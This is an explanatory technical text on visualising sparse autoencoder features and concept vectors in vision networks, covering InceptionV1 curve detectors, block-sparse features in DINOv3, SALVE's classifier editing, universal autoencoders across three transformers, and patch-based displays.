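Activation maximisation can target any direction, so the difficulty is finding meaningful ones. A sparse autoencoder learns candidates from a layer's activations, without labels. Its encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature activations z, usually longer than h. Its decoder multiplies each feature activation by a learned vector and adds up the results. These vectors form the dictionary. Training makes the sum as close as possible to h while keeping most feature activations at or near zero. Some versions achieve this sparsity by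 penalising the total size of the feature activations, and others, called TopK, by keeping only the K largest.

The units A and B are enough for a tiny sparse autoencoder with three features:

| Feature | Encoder | Dictionary vector |
|---|---|---|
| Car | ReLU(A − B) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | ReLU(B − A) | (0, 1) |
| Boat | ReLU(A + B − 1) | (1, 1) |

For a boat, the encoder outputs 0, 0 and 1, and the dictionary turns them back into (1, 1). The car and dog features together would rebuild the same vector, but their activations add up to 2 instead of 1, so a sparsity penalty favours the boat feature.

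To visualise a feature, the program runs the image through the network and then the encoder, reads the feature's activation, and follows the gradient back through both to the pixels. For the car feature, this means maximising A − B. Maximising only A, the car's dictionary vector, would allow boats to reappear in the image. The encoder's weights are therefore a better target than the dictionary vector for showing what activates a feature. A TopK encoder sets most features to zero, and a feature at zero has no gradient, as with an inactive ReLU. Maximising the feature's value before the TopK selection avoids this problem.

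### Curve detectors between the neurons

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Training used ten positions from each ImageNet photograph. Positions with strong activity were more likely to be chosen, because most positions show background and produce little activity.

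The study then made images for the features with the 2017 method and compared them with real images from ten levels of activation. One feature in the second convolutional layer responded to a gradient of brightness. The original researchers had been unable to classify the neuron that contributed most to it. In mixed3b, a neuron that detected boundaries with fur on one side seemed to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

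The strongest evidence came from drawings instead of optimised images. The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues had studied left gaps between their preferred angles. When the study repeated their test with drawn curves, some of the new features responded at the missing angles. Visualising neurons one at a time could not have revealed these detectors, because no single neuron corresponded to them.

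Another neuron, 3b:359, responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was left over from imperfect separation. The study presents these cases as examples and did not measure how common they are. The mixed3b autoencoder was also trained on only one of the layer's branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters. In a later experiment with all the branches, many features were spread across several of them, though curve detectors were among the most concentrated.

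### One direction or a family of directions

Even with more curve detectors to fill the gaps, this description of the network may still be wrong. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons and the autoencoder's features each cover part of one continuous family of curves.

Suppose a layer stores a curve's angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A feature with direction (1, 0) responds with 1 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Its optimised image shows a curve at 0 degrees but doesn't show that curves at other angles lie on the same circle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs many separate features to cover the circle.

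Fel and colleagues instead group the dictionary vectors into blocks and let only a few blocks be active at once. The length of a block's activation measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction within the block indicates which variant is present. In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block responded to drawn curves at every angle. This is not very surprising, because a block that large can hold several separate features. DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, provides better evidence for grouping. Blocks of two to four directions described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did at the same accuracy.

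No single activation-maximisation image can represent a block, so researchers compute several. For one block in a DINOv3 transformer, the team chose points along paths through the observed activations and used MACO to compute an image for each. The images changed gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Targets that change gradually tend to produce images that change gradually, whatever the network has learned. The real patches displayed beside the images are therefore important, because they show that the network maps actual cabbages and cauliflowers to those points.

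### SALVE

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used sparse autoencoder features to edit a classifier, and activation maximisation to check what a feature meant before editing. The objective combines a feature's activation φ(x) with two familiar penalties:

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

TV is total variation, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The optimisation starts from noise and, in each round, applies random transformations much like those in the 2017 recipe.

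SALVE covers a convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16, both adapted to Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The autoencoder for ResNet-18 used the 512 numbers just before the classification layer, and the one for the ViT used the final CLS token. The published optimised image, from ResNet-18, shows circular shapes emerging from noise and then the texture of a golf ball. For the ViT, Flovik used heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph activate a feature. These highlighted a church and a spaniel for the corresponding features, but they don't show whether the optimisation would give legible images for a transformer.

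The golf ball is also an easy case. Its feature lies one step before the output and belongs almost entirely to one class, so an image for the golf-ball logit might look much the same. The encoder is also linear, with no ReLU or selection step. With two neurons, the third output of such an encoder is a fixed combination of the other two, plus a constant. The encoder can find useful directions, but it can't recover three independent features from two neurons, as the car, dog and boat example did. Its features can also be negative, so if a feature's average for a class is strongly negative, one would have to minimise the feature to visualise that class.

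The editing experiments tested the features more directly. Flovik reduced the classifier's weights on each neuron according to how much the chosen feature contributed to that neuron. Suppressing the main "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero in both networks and left the other classes largely unaffected. This is good evidence that the affected neurons matter for recognising churches, but weaker evidence about the feature alone, because the edit also reduces anything else those neurons contribute.

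A more surprising feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, presumably because the network could recognise churches by other features. The interpretation of this feature came from the photographs that activated it most.

Flovik trained ten autoencoders on the same ResNet-18 from different random starts. The autoencoders learned different features, but suppressing the main feature for a class had nearly the same effect whichever autoencoder it came from. An optimised image of a feature therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

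### The same feature in three transformers

Yamauchi and colleagues visualised sparse autoencoder features in a single ViT. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used such features to compare three transformers: DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3; SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images, as CLIP was; and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet images.

Each network has its own encoder and dictionary, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At every training step, the program picks a network at random, encodes its activations, and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all three networks for the same photographs. A feature that meant "curve" in one network and "grass" in another would rebuild the activations badly, so training pushes each feature towards the same meaning in all three networks.

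The team then chose a feature and computed one image per network with MACO. Most of the displayed features, including curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above, are recognisable in all three sets of images. DINOv2's images showed simple shapes and textures at a much larger scale than the others. Its "curves" feature also responded more strongly to large curves in photographs, which supports the difference in scale. The networks differ in several ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause of this difference.

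Requiring features to have the same meaning across networks also affects which features the method finds. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network and looked for dictionary vectors that matched the shared ones with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found matches for 38 per cent of the features in the ViT, 26 per cent in DINOv2 and 23 per cent in SigLIP. Many of the shared features may be real features that the separate autoencoders missed, but some may exist mainly because the training required all three networks to use the same set of features.

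### Concept vectors and their backgrounds

Researchers can also start from a concept, such as a car, and look for its direction. They collect photographs with and without cars and train a linear probe to separate them by a layer's activations. The probe's weights serve as a concept activation vector. But cars usually appear on roads, so a direction for roads can also separate the photographs.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied this problem in a late layer of ResNet50. They used 148 kinds of object, with 50 photographs containing each object and 50 without it. Ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average. They then collected photographs in which a probe had wrongly detected its object, and trained a new probe to separate these from other photographs without the object. The new probe detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy, although none of its training photographs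 contained it. Some of the mistaken photographs may have contained similar objects, such as lorries instead of cars, so this result may not come only from backgrounds.

To see what the probes had learned, the team maximised the cosine similarity between a layer's activations and each concept vector, using Lucent's version of the 2017 transformations. The image for an ordinary "car" probe contained vegetation and pieces of road. The team then removed the part of the car probe's direction, v, that lay along the direction of the probe trained on mistakes, u. If both vectors have length 1, the remainder is v − (u·v)u. For example, removing u = (0, 1) from v = (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.8, 0). Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in the new image.

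The images also differed between ordinary probes and segmentation probes, which are trained on outlines of the object in each picture. The images from segmentation probes showed boats with less water, cars with less road and horses with less grass. This was consistent with a separate test in which the team replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, close to guessing, while that of segmentation probes fell only from 63 to 59 per cent.

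The optimised images did not show finer differences between probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe them as "largely consistent", and two ways of combining ordinary and segmentation probes gave highly similar results. The images also did not clearly show that many "building" probes relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky, whereas heat maps on photographs showed this immediately. The most activating photographs had suggested the contrast between roads and shiny car parts, but the team found them less effective than optimised images for identifying misleading background features. The researchers made these judgements by eye.

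### Showing patches instead of computing images

Sparse autoencoder features can be visualised with real images instead of optimisation. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers used real images to label 6,600 features from nearly all depths of a ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. For each feature, they displayed the patches, whole photographs and classes that activated it most. Other studies often show only the photographs, but the researchers report that adding patches and classes made features considerably easier to interpret.

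In a blind test, the researchers rated 640 displays per layer, a mix of features and neurons, as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen people from outside the field did a similar test. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The result supports visualising learned directions instead of neurons, but the test did not compare patches with optimised images.

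Patches are particularly useful in early layers, where features mostly detect small local patterns. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lies within a single patch. Viewing the patch shows the corner and its position in the grid without the other details of a whole photograph. An optimised image could easily hide this dependence on position, because the random shifts usually applied during optimisation favour patterns that activate the feature at many alignments.

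Other early features respond to a position, such as one row of patches, almost regardless of what is there. A map of their average activation over many photographs shows this clearly. Activation maximisation is poorly suited to these features because changing the image content hardly changes their response.

A patch can mislead in the opposite way, by leaving out something that affects the feature, because attention lets the patch's token depend on the rest of the image. In the heat maps that Thasarathan and colleagues made for a "brown grass" feature, the feature was active only on grass, but some of the optimised images for it also contained birds. They take this as a sign that animals influence the feature. The birds might instead be a by-product of the optimisation. To help decide, it would be useful to add a bird near the grass in a photograph and measure whether the feature's activation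 on the grass rises.
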